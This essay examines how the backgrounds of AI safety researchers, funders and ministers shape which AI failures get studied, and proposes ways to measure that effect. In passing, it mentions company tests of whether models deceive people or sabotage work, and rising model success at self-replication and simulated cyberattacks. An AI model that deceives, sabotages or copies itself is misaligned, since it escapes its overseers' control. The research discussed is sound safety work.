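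Some disagreements about severity have little to do with the raters' identities. One expert on the panel described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, which makes them less likely to get a transplant. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths as harm, or to compare them with what would happen under the most plausible alternative, an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover. Two women with the same training could rate the harm very differently if they answered that question differently.

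### Who finds failures in tests?

The best-known example of a researcher's background leading to a discovery predates current chatbots. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

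All three companies' systems were right at least 87% of the time overall, so a tester who looked only at the average could have missed the problem. After Buolamwini and Gebru separated the results by skin type and gender, anyone could repeat the test. Buolamwini's experience helped her notice the problem, but she also drew on her computer science training to measure it. This is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often people from affected groups miss such failures or how often other people find them.

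Companies now often pay people to rate whether a chatbot's answers are safe. These raters are easier to study because many of them can judge the same conversation. In one part of the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), more than 100 Americans of different genders, ages and ethnic groups rated each of 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot. Most datasets of this kind combine the ratings into a single answer, but this one keeps them all so that researchers can see who disagreed.

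That matters most when a small group sees a harm that others miss. Suppose that 10% of raters speak African American English, and that 60% of them find a certain answer insulting, compared with 20% of the other raters. Only 24% of all raters would object. A company that went by the majority would record the answer as safe, even though most of the raters who speak African American English found it insulting.

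Individuals also differ a great deal within each group. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used these 350 conversations to measure how closely the language model GPT-4 agreed with human raters. The median rater's correlation with the average of everyone's scores was only 0.51. GPT-4's agreement with raters varied substantially among people of the same race and gender, so one Black woman's ratings may not represent Black women's views. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed better with some groups than with others.

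Red-teamers have to find a failure as well as judge it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people attack a model with prompts about particular demographic groups, then compared how different raters judged the results. Raters who belonged to the group in question were more sensitive to problems than other raters. This is again evidence about judging, since the raters were looking at conversations that somebody else had produced.

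More recent work on red-teaming provides less evidence about the effects of background. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can reveal failures that expert red-teamers might not anticipate, such as those that arise across cultures or languages. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming, lists gender and age among the personal characteristics that affect people's perspectives and the tasks they get, but it doesn't estimate the size of these effects.

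Differences between testers could affect what a team finds. Suppose a tester who grew up with African American English has a 30% chance of finding the bank chatbot's dialect failure in a day's work, and any other tester has a 5% chance. If they work independently, a team of ten other testers would find it about 40% of the time. Replacing two of them with testers who grew up with the dialect would raise that to about 67%. The same change would make no difference for a failure that everyone is equally likely to notice.

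These numbers are invented, and a linguist who had studied the dialect might do as well as someone who grew up speaking it. To separate the effect of linguistic training from that of speaking the dialect, a company would have to compare linguists and other testers who speak it with linguists and other testers who don't. Comparing only Black and white testers could confuse knowledge of the dialect with race.

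Some red-teaming also depends less on what a tester thinks of. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* uses an algorithm to generate attacks. Such an algorithm can try far more prompts than a person can, but someone still has to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the only measure of success is whether the model gives instructions for a crime, the algorithm won't report cases where the model misunderstands a customer.

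*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners' goals for red-teaming shaped the prompts they collected, which in turn shaped what they counted as a failure. Only three of the practitioners interviewed had developed techniques for testing longer conversations instead of single questions and answers. A tester restricted to single questions might see the bank's chatbot misread "my card be declining", but whatever her background, she would not see the customer rephrase the question, get another useless answer and give up.

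## Could money, employers and methods explain the agenda better?

Money, employers and research methods probably explain much of what AI safety researchers study, but each explains only part of it. For example, the cost of recruiting participants may explain why so few people study addiction to AI, but not why so few safety researchers test for bias, which often needs no participants. The field's makeup could still matter too, because people decide what to fund and whom to hire.

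### Which topics win grants in medicine

Medicine has better funding data than AI safety does, because NIH keeps records of the applications it turns down. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) examined 157,549 applications for NIH's standard research grant from 2011 to 2015. Black scientists' applications succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for white scientists.

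Software sorted the applications into 150 topics. Black scientists more often proposed to study people, especially health disparities and disease prevention. Eight topics accounted for 37.5% of their applications, and six of those eight had success rates significantly below average. Across all 150 topics, success rates ranged from 28.7% for research on smell to 7.5% for a topic whose typical words were "ovary", "fertility" and "reproductive".

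According to the paper's abstract, topic choice accounts for over 20% of the racial gap in funding, but that figure covers only the applications that reviewers chose to discuss. Adjusting for topic shrank the gap among those applications from 3.2 percentage points to 2.5. At the earlier stage, where reviewers reject nearly half of all applications without discussion, the adjustment shrank the gap only from 8.6 points to 8.2.

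Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics to others. One of them, Michael Lauer, then led a reanalysis that found a different cause. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examined 96,697 first-time applications and identified the 15 topics that accounted for half of Black scientists' applications.

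| | The 15 topics | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers discussed the application | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Median score (lower is better) | 40 | 39 |
| NIH funded the application | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Reviewers treated the two groups of topics about equally. But NIH divides its money among 24 institutes and centres, and an application's chances depend on which one receives it. The eye institute funded 15.5% of these applications, while the institutes for child health and minority health each funded 6.2%. After Lauer and colleagues adjusted for the institutes' success rates, topic no longer predicted funding, but their measure of the racial gap fell by only 14%.

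A subject can get a lot of money even when its applicants have a low success rate. The cancer institute funded 6.6% of these applications, but that came to 1,045 grants, more than three times as many as the eye institute made. It had the largest budget and the most applicants. The number of grants comes closer to measuring the research agenda than the success rate does, because the success rate measures how much competition applicants face.

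The same data suggest that background matters too. Half of Black scientists' applications were on the 15 topics, compared with a quarter of everyone else's. Part of that difference arises because Lauer and colleagues chose the topics by looking at where Black scientists applied. Even on these topics, 97% of the applications came from other scientists. Still, if Black scientists tend to propose research that goes to institutes with more applicants per grant, published research will understate how much their interests differ from other scientists'.

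### What AI safety funders ask for

AI safety has no comparable set of records. Funders often announce what they want and whom they have funded, but they rarely publish the applications they rejected, and companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research. This makes it hard to tell how concentrated the money is.

Some important organisations depend on a few donors. MATS Research says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. MATS has contributed to about 185 papers, so a decision by these three donors could affect a good deal of research, even though mentors choose individual projects.

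In their own documents, two funders ask for technical work on advanced systems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, lists characterising and forecasting misalignment first among the aims of its research agenda. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute looks for gaps in current approaches that it can turn into well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. A computer scientist who had never thought about AI safety could work on one of those problems, but a linguist who wanted to study habitual *be* would have more trouble finding a suitable one.

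Public money has also gone to broader subjects. In 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced a programme on AI's effects on society, with curbing the spread of fake images on online platforms as an example. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the programme made 20 initial grants of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The institute also says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants for work on solutions to AI risks.

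In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) argue that technical wording in calls for proposals discourages researchers who work with human participants from applying. That is plausible, but they did not test whether different wording attracts different applicants. Funders may also write technical calls because they expect mostly technical applicants.

### The UK institute drops bias

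The AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a sponsor changing an agenda, because a minister announced the change and the institute described its work before and after. When the institute was founded as the AI Safety Institute, its parent department, DSIT, set out four areas for early tests in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). One was societal impacts, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

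The institute did carry out some of this work. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described a test in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. For a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, it recommended diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The institute also found that image generators sometimes produced mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

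But the institute's attention had begun to shift before it was renamed. The same document said that later work on society would focus on AI's effects on people's psychology and beliefs. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* gave results from tests of cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but none from tests of bias.

After the renaming in February 2025, the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle, 2025). Some of the work may therefore have moved rather than stopped, but the letter includes no budgets that would show whether it did.

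The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* later listed six areas of risk: cyberattacks, scientific misuse, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not on the list, but the last two areas go beyond national security and include overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to chatbots. The agenda still covers career advice, but the institute planned to study whether taking a model's advice leaves people better or worse off, whereas in 2024 it had tested whether the advice depended on their parents' jobs.

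It has since paid for a study of how AI companion apps foster emotional dependency, according to ADAPT's *AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin Secures Major UK Grant*. The study's topic is close to one of the subjects that Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost nobody publishing on at conferences.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". According to Fortune (2025), Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. He had a point, since three of its four original areas were misuse, system security and loss of control, but the first plan also included bias and the later one did not.

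The backgrounds of the institute's researchers are unlikely to explain this change, because the minister ordered it. But an institute that no longer works on bias has little reason to hire people who study it, so after a few years its staff would include few of them. An analyst who counted the staff at that point could easily conclude that its makeup had produced the agenda.

### What companies make possible

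Companies influence the agenda partly by controlling access. Safety engineers at leading companies have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions or writing code, and MATS Research says people outside those companies can't study this work.

Access cannot explain why so few people study the dialect failure, however. Anyone can type "my card be declining" into a public chatbot.

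Companies may also prefer flattering results. A manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that companies have a business incentive to make their models seem extremely robust. That could explain why companies' reports have so little detail on bias. But the same companies publish unflattering tests of whether their models deceive people or sabotage work. If commercial incentives explain the difference, companies must have some reason to find one kind of embarrassing result more acceptable than another. Possible reasons include regulation, customers' concerns and the interests of the companies' own safety staff.

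### The cost of studying people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to learn why AI safety and ethics researchers so rarely collect data from people. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Worries about publication and careers scored only about 1. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued studies with participants more than they carried them out.

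One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The comparison is extreme, because the abandoned study involved neuroscience and the lower estimate can hardly include anyone's salary. Computational work is also quicker. One researcher who was running large studies of people reportedly wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months.

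These costs help explain why about 94% of safety papers use automated scores. They are also a good explanation for the shortage of work on deskilling, since researchers usually have to test people more than once to find out whether they lose an ability.

Cost is a poor explanation for the shortage of safety research on bias. The UK institute's career-advice test needed only invented teenagers and a model's answers. Most ethics papers also use no human participants, and they mention race far more often than safety papers do.

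Researchers' training affects which methods they think are useful. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate methods with and without participants for four risks. For a serious risk that already exists, their statistical model implies that sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods with participants 0.74 points higher than methods without them, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For a serious but more distant risk, such as human extinction, the differences were about 0.41 points for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 for technical researchers. Some caution about using participants to study extinction is sensible, because researchers can't run a trial of it.

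Bo and colleagues found most respondents through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Technical researchers with no interest in studying people were probably less likely to answer, so the real difference between disciplines may be larger than they measured.

Gender can affect research in an unexpected direction. One interviewee in a highly theoretical group avoided studies of people because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". In a comparison of women's and men's topics, she would count as evidence that gender makes no difference, even though it influenced her choice.

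A doctoral student described a similar problem with an adviser who cared mainly about benchmarks. The student planned to fit in the questions that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Anyone classifying the thesis by its title and abstract might miss those questions.

### Shared beliefs and trusted referrals

Some critics think AI safety's agenda comes from a shared culture. Political scientists use the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and about what counts as good evidence on it. Bo and colleagues cite *Building the epistemic community of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2023) among works that criticise the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for encouraging people to think alike and exclude outsiders.

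An explanation based on worldview competes with explanations based on gender, race or region. It is still consistent with the idea that a field's makeup matters, because worldview is part of that makeup.

Hiring could keep such a culture going even if nobody intended it to. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the field has too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so organisations hire cautiously and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within established research agendas. A newcomer who had noticed a failure outside those agendas would have to find a job before persuading anyone to study it.

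That may change as AI takes over more of the experiments. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

Another complaint is that training programmes produce too many researchers and too few managers, advocates and policy specialists. One critic counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to do research. An experienced recruiter replied that a technical person can learn to manage a team, but that it is hard to teach a manager without technical training enough to set research priorities.

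The shortage of non-research roles cannot explain why researchers study interpretability rather than dialects, since both are research. But it may affect who sets priorities. If organisations choose their managers from among former fellows, those managers will have passed through the same technical selection as the people doing the experiments.

The field's leaders want more than an expansion of its current work. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a private meeting on existential risk answered a survey about priorities. Forty-three wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while the group on average wanted slightly less effort on the danger of AI itself taking over. Only about 15% put technical safety research among their top three areas for significantly more resources.

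A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had recommended memos about AI-assisted seizures of power before surveying their opinions. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. Neither could show how much the memos had affected the answers.

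### New capabilities and incidents

Events can change a research agenda even when the researchers stay the same. Kyle justified the UK AI Security Institute's new focus partly by citing a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on its tests of self-replication, in which a system tries to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In spring 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. A researcher of any background might reasonably spend more time on cyberattacks after reading that.

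Incidents also shape the research agenda. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment after incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and a higher estimated risk is a good reason to study misalignment more.

But new capabilities and incidents become public to everyone at about the same time, so they explain why a whole field changes direction better than they explain why two researchers choose different topics in the same year.

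People also have to notice an event before they can respond to it. The UK institute noticed the rise in self-replication because it had already built tests for it. A bank customer who gets a useless answer may give up, leaving no incident to investigate.

A striking result does not always keep a topic on the agenda, either. The career-advice test found a large bias, and the institute still moved away from the topic. Somebody had to judge that cyberattacks were more urgent. That judgement may well have been right, but it did not follow from the test results.

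### The people behind the budgets

The makeup of the group that makes funding decisions can also affect which topics get funded. Hoppe and colleagues found that 2.4% of NIH's reviewers and 2.1% of its applicants were Black, and suggested that a more diverse group of reviewers might judge some applications differently. Lauer and colleagues found that reviewers already scored the topics alike, which makes it less likely that a more diverse group would change which topics win grants. The makeup of the group that divides money among NIH's institutes might matter more.

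A Conservative government included bias in the UK institute's 2023 plan, and a Labour minister excluded it in the 2025 plan. One case can't separate the effect of new ministers from that of new capabilities or foreign policy, but a count of the institute's researchers would not have shown the change of ministers.

If leadership matters in AI safety as it did in the patent data on women's health, the relevant leaders may include grant-makers and company managers as well as senior researchers.

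Suppose a foundation that makes 100 grants a year hires a linguist, who persuades it to reserve 20 of them for failures involving language. Computer scientists who need money start to study dialects. The mix of researchers hasn't changed, so an analyst would attribute the new work to funding rather than to who the researchers are. Funding did cause the change, but the foundation changed its funding because of the person it hired.

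## How could the effect be measured in AI safety?

The effect of a field's makeup on its research agenda has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the same field with two different mixes of people at the same time. Published papers and fellowship admissions could provide some of the evidence, and some fairly cheap experiments could provide more. All of these methods would need far more people than one fellowship admits.

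### Defining the effect

An *estimand* is the quantity that a study is trying to find. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should state it in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. Here it is the change in the share of a field's work on a failure mode if the mix of researchers changed and all else stayed fixed. Write *Y*(*w*) for that share of work when women are a fraction *w* of researchers. The effect of going from 20% women to 30% is then

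*Y*(30%) − *Y*(20%).

The same definition works for linguists, people from Africa or people who expect superhuman AI within ten years.

"All else" should include the size of the field, its total budget and the AI systems available to study. It should not include which topics existing researchers choose, because newcomers may influence those choices. Defined this way, the effect is the composition effect plus the exposure effect, plus any change newcomers cause in how funders divide the budget.

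An analyst has to say which newcomers the definition refers to. The women next in line for a fellowship probably have much the same training and interests as the current fellows, while women hired from linguistics departments would probably bring different ones and could change the agenda more. The analyst also has to say whether "work" means papers, working hours or money.

For each researcher, the ideal dataset would record:

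- what they worked on, including projects they never published;
- their gender, race, training, employer and beliefs about AI, and where they grew up as well as where they work;
- what they wanted to study before they joined the field;
- whether they chose their topic or somebody else did.

Data on researchers' early interests matters most, because without it selection looks like an effect of background. Fellowships already collect some of this information. MATS asks applicants about their motivation and preferred research tracks at the first stage, before mentors have selected anyone.

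Some journals publish contribution statements, which can help show who chose a paper's topic. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) credits four of its seven authors with "conceptualization." An analyst could give those four more weight than the other three, although the term can mean anything from having the original idea to improving it in a meeting.

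### A regression and what it can hide

With such data, the simplest analysis is a regression in which each observation is one author of one paper:

*T* = *α* + *βW* + *year* + *venue* + *subfield* + *ε*.

*T* is 1 if the paper is mainly about the failure mode and 0 otherwise. *W* is 1 if the author is a woman and 0 if the author is a man. The constant *α* is the chance that a man writes about the failure mode in some reference year, venue and subfield.

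The *year* term accounts for events that affect everyone, such as the release of a model that turns out to scheme. The *venue* and *subfield* terms account for conferences and research areas, such as interpretability, that favour certain topics. *ε* covers everything else, including any unrecorded early interests. *β* is the average difference between women and men who published in the same year, venue and subfield. If *β* is 0.05, women are five percentage points more likely to write about the failure mode.

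Similar terms can represent race, discipline, region or worldview. The analysis should also account for people who write several papers, because ten papers on dialect by one linguist are much weaker evidence about linguists than ten papers by ten different linguists.

Controlling for subfield can hide the effect. Suppose a field has 200 women and 800 men. In language testing, 20% of researchers of either gender study dialect failures, and in interpretability 5% do. If 120 of the women and 240 of the men work in language testing and the rest work in interpretability, then 14% of all women study dialect failures, compared with 9.5% of men. But *β* is zero, because women and men in the same subfield are equally likely to study these failures.

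If the women went into language testing because they cared about failures like this one, the regression removes the effect it was meant to measure. Gupta acknowledges that comparing only trials of the same disease has the same weakness.

The control can also create a gap. Suppose interpretability teams hold women to a higher standard and hire only women already known for work on scheming. Women in interpretability would then study scheming more than their male colleagues, even if women in general were no more interested in it than men.

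More than half of the race-focused papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared at three small ethics conferences, so comparing only authors at the same conference would also discard much of the difference between people who study race and people who don't.

It would be best to run the regression controlling only for year, then add venue and subfield, and publish both results. The first result comes closer to the composition effect, while the second shows only whether women and men in the same venue and subfield choose different topics. Neither shows that gender caused the choice.

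### Guessing gender and race from names

Bibliometric studies usually guess gender from first names because publication databases rarely record it. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) does this for every version of each author's name in the OpenAlex database and flags authors whose name variants suggest different genders.

Even random mistakes in labeling authors' gender make a true gap between women and men look smaller. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 authors are women and the rest are men, that 20% of women and 10% of men study a certain failure, and that software mislabels a tenth of each gender at random. The measured shares would be about 17.5% for women and 10.4% for men, so the gap would appear to be about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

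| Software's label | Women | Men | Share who study the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 225 | 75 | 17.5% |
| Man | 25 | 675 | 10.4% |

The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is about 7.1. Most of this underestimate comes from the 75 mislabelled men, who make up a quarter of the people labelled as women. In a field with 10% women, men would make up half of those labelled as women, and the measured gap would be 4.9 points.

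Real software often does better. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) tested its method of labelling authors as women or men on 2,351 authors from an existing validation dataset. The method mislabelled 4.2% of those it classed as women and 2.4% of those it classed as men. An older method's error rates for the same authors were 12.3% and 1.8%. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 9.3 points with the newer method and 8.6 with the older one.

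An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them, which in the invented example means dividing 7.1 by 0.714. Gupta uses probabilities instead of labels. One trial in that study had investigators called Mishal, Muhammad, Muhammad and Amir. Based on their names, their probabilities of being a woman were 0.97, 0, 0 and 0.54, which Gupta averaged to count the team as 38% women.

Those probabilities come from birth and census records, though, not from lists of researchers. If a name is equally common among women and men but nine in ten people in a field are men, a researcher with that name has about a 10% chance of being a woman, not 50%.

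Errors that vary by country are harder to correct. *Who benefits from altmetrics?* (2023) adds extra random errors to test whether its results hold, but that test wouldn't reveal a problem if the software failed mainly on non-Western names.

AI safety may be a small enough field that researchers could check its makeup by hand. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) looked up the gender of 150 prominent authors on fairness in language processing and 600 on other topics, using their profiles, personal websites and employers' pages. Only one person's gender remained unknown. But these people published often, and a student with one paper and no website would be harder to find.

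Names are a worse guide to race. If half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, no rule based on surname can sort them correctly. Software that labels only high-confidence cases would leave out everyone with that name, and the Black researchers who remained might not be typical.

### Asking people directly

Names also can't show how people describe themselves. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) points out that the software returns male or female, although researchers who use it usually say they are measuring gender. Self-reports avoid this problem and are the only practical source of data on worldview.

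Measuring the effect depends on people being willing to answer demographic questions. MATS doesn't know the gender of around two-fifths of its applicants, and these gaps would bias the results if people who study discrimination are more willing to answer. More applicants might answer if they were told that mentors won't see their responses, or if they could describe themselves in their own words.

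A trusted outsider could hold the identity data separately from the records of people's research, join the two, and release only the results. Removing names isn't enough in a field this small. Anyone who knew the field could probably identify a linguist from Lagos who works on scheming at a particular company.

Small groups also make pass rates hard to estimate. In MATS's cohort 10, one of 25 non-binary applicants met the mentors' standard, a pass rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19.5%. Combining four cohorts gives seven of 70, with an interval of about 5% to 19%, which is still too wide to tell whether non-binary applicants do better or worse than others. Publishing a count of one or two people next to their research topics is also a privacy risk.

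Merging small groups protects privacy and makes the estimate more precise, but it can make the result meaningless. A category such as "not white" would combine researchers in Beijing with Black researchers in Atlanta, though the two groups have no special reason to notice the same failures. For some groups, careful interviews would be more informative than a regression.

A survey could also cover work that never reaches a journal or conference. Researchers could report what percentage of last month's working hours they spent on each of 20 failure modes, and how much money they spent on AI agents for each. A company employee might be able to report that she spent 30% of her time studying scheming even if she couldn't describe the project. People misremember how they spend their time, but a count of conference papers would miss her work entirely.

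### Separating new people from new habits

If the mix of researchers and the research agenda both change, a decomposition can show how much of the change in agenda would follow directly from the change in mix. For example, if women rise from 20% to 30% of authors while work on a failure mode becomes more common among both genders, a decomposition can separate the change due to the new gender mix from the change within each gender.

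| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of authors | 20% | 30% |
| Women who study the failure | 15% | 17% |
| Men who study the failure | 10% | 12% |
| All authors who study the failure | 11% | 13.5% |

The overall share rises by 2.5 points. At the original rates, replacing 10% of the authors, all men, with women adds 0.10 × (15 − 10) = 0.5 points. The other 2 points come from higher rates within each gender. (Using the later rates also gives 0.5, because the gap between women and men stays at five points.)

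The change in makeup may have caused more or less than a fifth of the rise. If the women who joined the field persuaded everyone else to take the failure seriously, the change might have caused all 2.5 points. If a famous incident persuaded them instead, the change caused at most 0.5 points. If men gave up the topic because women had taken it over, as Dai and Xia's results for doctoral students suggest can happen, the effect could be below 0.5 points.

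To narrow this down, an AI safety study would need to follow individuals over time, as Truffa and Wong did. This is another reason to keep records on people as well as papers.

### Why one cohort is too small

Suppose 10% of men and 15% of women study a failure mode. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5% significance test, needs this many people in each group:

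*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual choices vary, and 0.05 is the size of the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. Even if half of them were women, a study of one cohort could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 10% versus 30%. Reaching 680 women and 680 men would take more than eleven such cohorts. If only a quarter of the participants were women, the study would need about 2,000 people in total, because the extra men only partly make up for the shortage of women.

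Rare topics are much harder to study. Detecting a difference between 1% and 1.5% takes about 7,700 people per group, which is probably more than the whole field. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers mainly about scheming in six years of conferences. If women wrote a quarter of them, that would be three or four papers, and one prolific woman could double the total. Combining scheming with control and dangerous capabilities would help, but the answer would be less specific.

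### What experiments could show

Organisations can randomly assign places, mentors and colleagues, and each of these would reveal a different part of the effect.

| Design | Effect it identifies |
|---|---|
| Comparing applicants just above and below an admission cutoff | What a place does to borderline applicants' topics and, if the result differs by group, the composition effect of giving those places to different people |
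| Lottery among near-equal applicants | The same, for everyone in the lottery |
| Random assignment of mentors or peers | The exposure effect |
| Change in selection rules | The combined effect of everything the new rule changes, including who gets in |
| Different panels ranking the same failures | The effect on stated priorities, not on research |

**Cutoffs.** People just above a cutoff should be almost the same as people just below it, so later differences between them probably come from the place itself. Suppose an analyst finds these shares working on a failure mode two years later:

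| | Admitted | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline women | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Borderline men | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

Giving 100 of these places to women instead of men would then add four people to the work on that failure. Comparing only the people admitted would give an estimate of five, which is too high because some people would do the work even without a place, and slightly more women than men would do so.

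This is a true composition effect, but it doesn't explain why the women differ. The reason could be their training, for instance.

MATS used a score to decide which applicants reached its final stage in 2026, but the cutoff would make a poor natural experiment. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, some people advanced without the required score, for example because they did well on a coding test or because a language model recommended them for a particular mentor. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the normal way, so clearing the cutoff didn't lead to a place for them and there is nothing to compare. It is also unclear where the cutoff was, because MATS gives it as 0.00 but describes a group with an average score of 2.12 as being below it.

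A stricter rule, such as a firm minimum score, might work better. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes a minimum at around the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reach the final stage, and says this would exclude nobody with a real chance. However, in its own table, about 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked were below the 30th percentile, which suggests the minimum would exclude some applicants with a real chance. That is a reason for MATS to hesitate, but it would also make the cutoff more useful to an analyst, who could compare people on either side who had a real chance of a place.

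Each MATS mentor could name a few applicants who seem equally good and let the programme draw lots among them. Researchers could then compare the applicants who got places with those who didn't. Mentors would lose little if they really couldn't tell the applicants apart. In cohort 10, MATS offered places to 126 people and put another 63 on a waiting list, but comparing these two groups wouldn't be fair because mentors had ranked the people on the waiting list lower.

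If each cohort drew 30 winners from 60 entrants, it would take more than 20 cohorts to reach 680 winners, so several fellowships would have to pool their results. Some of the losers would also join another fellowship, so the lottery would measure what one fellowship adds rather than what training in AI safety adds.

To test how mentors affect what researchers study, a fellowship programme could randomly assign fellows among the mentors willing to take them. Mentors propose the projects, so fellows would almost automatically work on their mentors' topics during the fellowship. An analyst should therefore look at what fellows study a year or two after they leave. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of having a particular mentor, and it couldn't separate the effect of the mentor's gender from that of their discipline if the women who mentor are more often social scientists than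 the men.

Peers are easier to randomise. If a programme randomly assigned 120 fellows, 30 of them women, to 12 discussion groups of ten, most groups would have between one and four women. The analyst could then check whether men from the groups with more women later chose different topics. But members of a group influence each other, so 12 groups would provide much less information than 120 separate people.

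This experiment could also test whether rivalry matters. If rivalry leads men to avoid topics that the women in their group work on, the effect should be stronger among fellows who will apply for the same jobs.

The selection process MATS introduced in 2026 is a poor natural experiment because women's pass rate didn't clearly change and, as MATS notes, the applicants also changed from cohort to cohort. MATS expects a cleaner comparison once cohorts 11 and 12 have also used the new process. More cohorts would reduce the noise, but they couldn't show what would have happened under the old rules.

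A better test would be for a programme to try a new rule with half of its mentors, chosen at random. For example, MATS could drop its penalty for less relevant experience for half of the mentors, which might let in more linguists and political scientists, and an analyst could compare what the two halves produced. The experiment would measure the combined effect of a wider mix of disciplines and anything else the penalty affects, such as the time mentors spend teaching fellows to code.

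Two checks from Truffa and Wong would be useful here. They found that research on gender rose most at the universities where women's share of students rose most, as one would expect if the women caused the increase. They also tested whether universities that admitted women moved into fast-growing subfields in general, and found no sharp increase. If a new selection rule increased work on dialects and every other fashionable topic by the same amount, the programme probably just became better at following fashion.

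A panel experiment takes the least time. The organisers would describe the same failures to everyone, ask each person to rank them privately, and then randomly assign people to panels with different mixes of members. Differences between the private rankings show how priorities would change if the panel had different members. Changes in the rankings after discussion show how members influence each other.

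A study could be partly modelled on Saeri and colleagues' expert survey, with two changes. Every participant should rank all the risks on the list, not only the ones they know about, and the organisers could randomly vary whose answers each participant sees.

Fellowships can run exercises like this on a large scale. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which about 394 applicants evaluated the same hypothetical research direction. The test was meant to measure ability rather than priorities, and MATS flagged some applicants for cheating by misusing AI tools. Such cheating would be a serious problem in a panel experiment, because people who let the same chatbot do the ranking would give similar answers whatever their backgrounds.

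### Judging neglect without choosing an agenda

These methods all measure whether the research agenda would change, but they cannot show that the change would be an improvement. Extra papers on one failure usually mean fewer on another, and an analyst who starts by deciding that dialect failures deserve 10% of the field's effort has already assumed which balance is better.

One option is to compare the field's effort with several standards and publish all the comparisons. One such standard is experts' ratings of how severe each risk is. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the researchers didn't ask how easily research could reduce each risk, and a severe problem that nobody knows how to work on may not deserve more staff.

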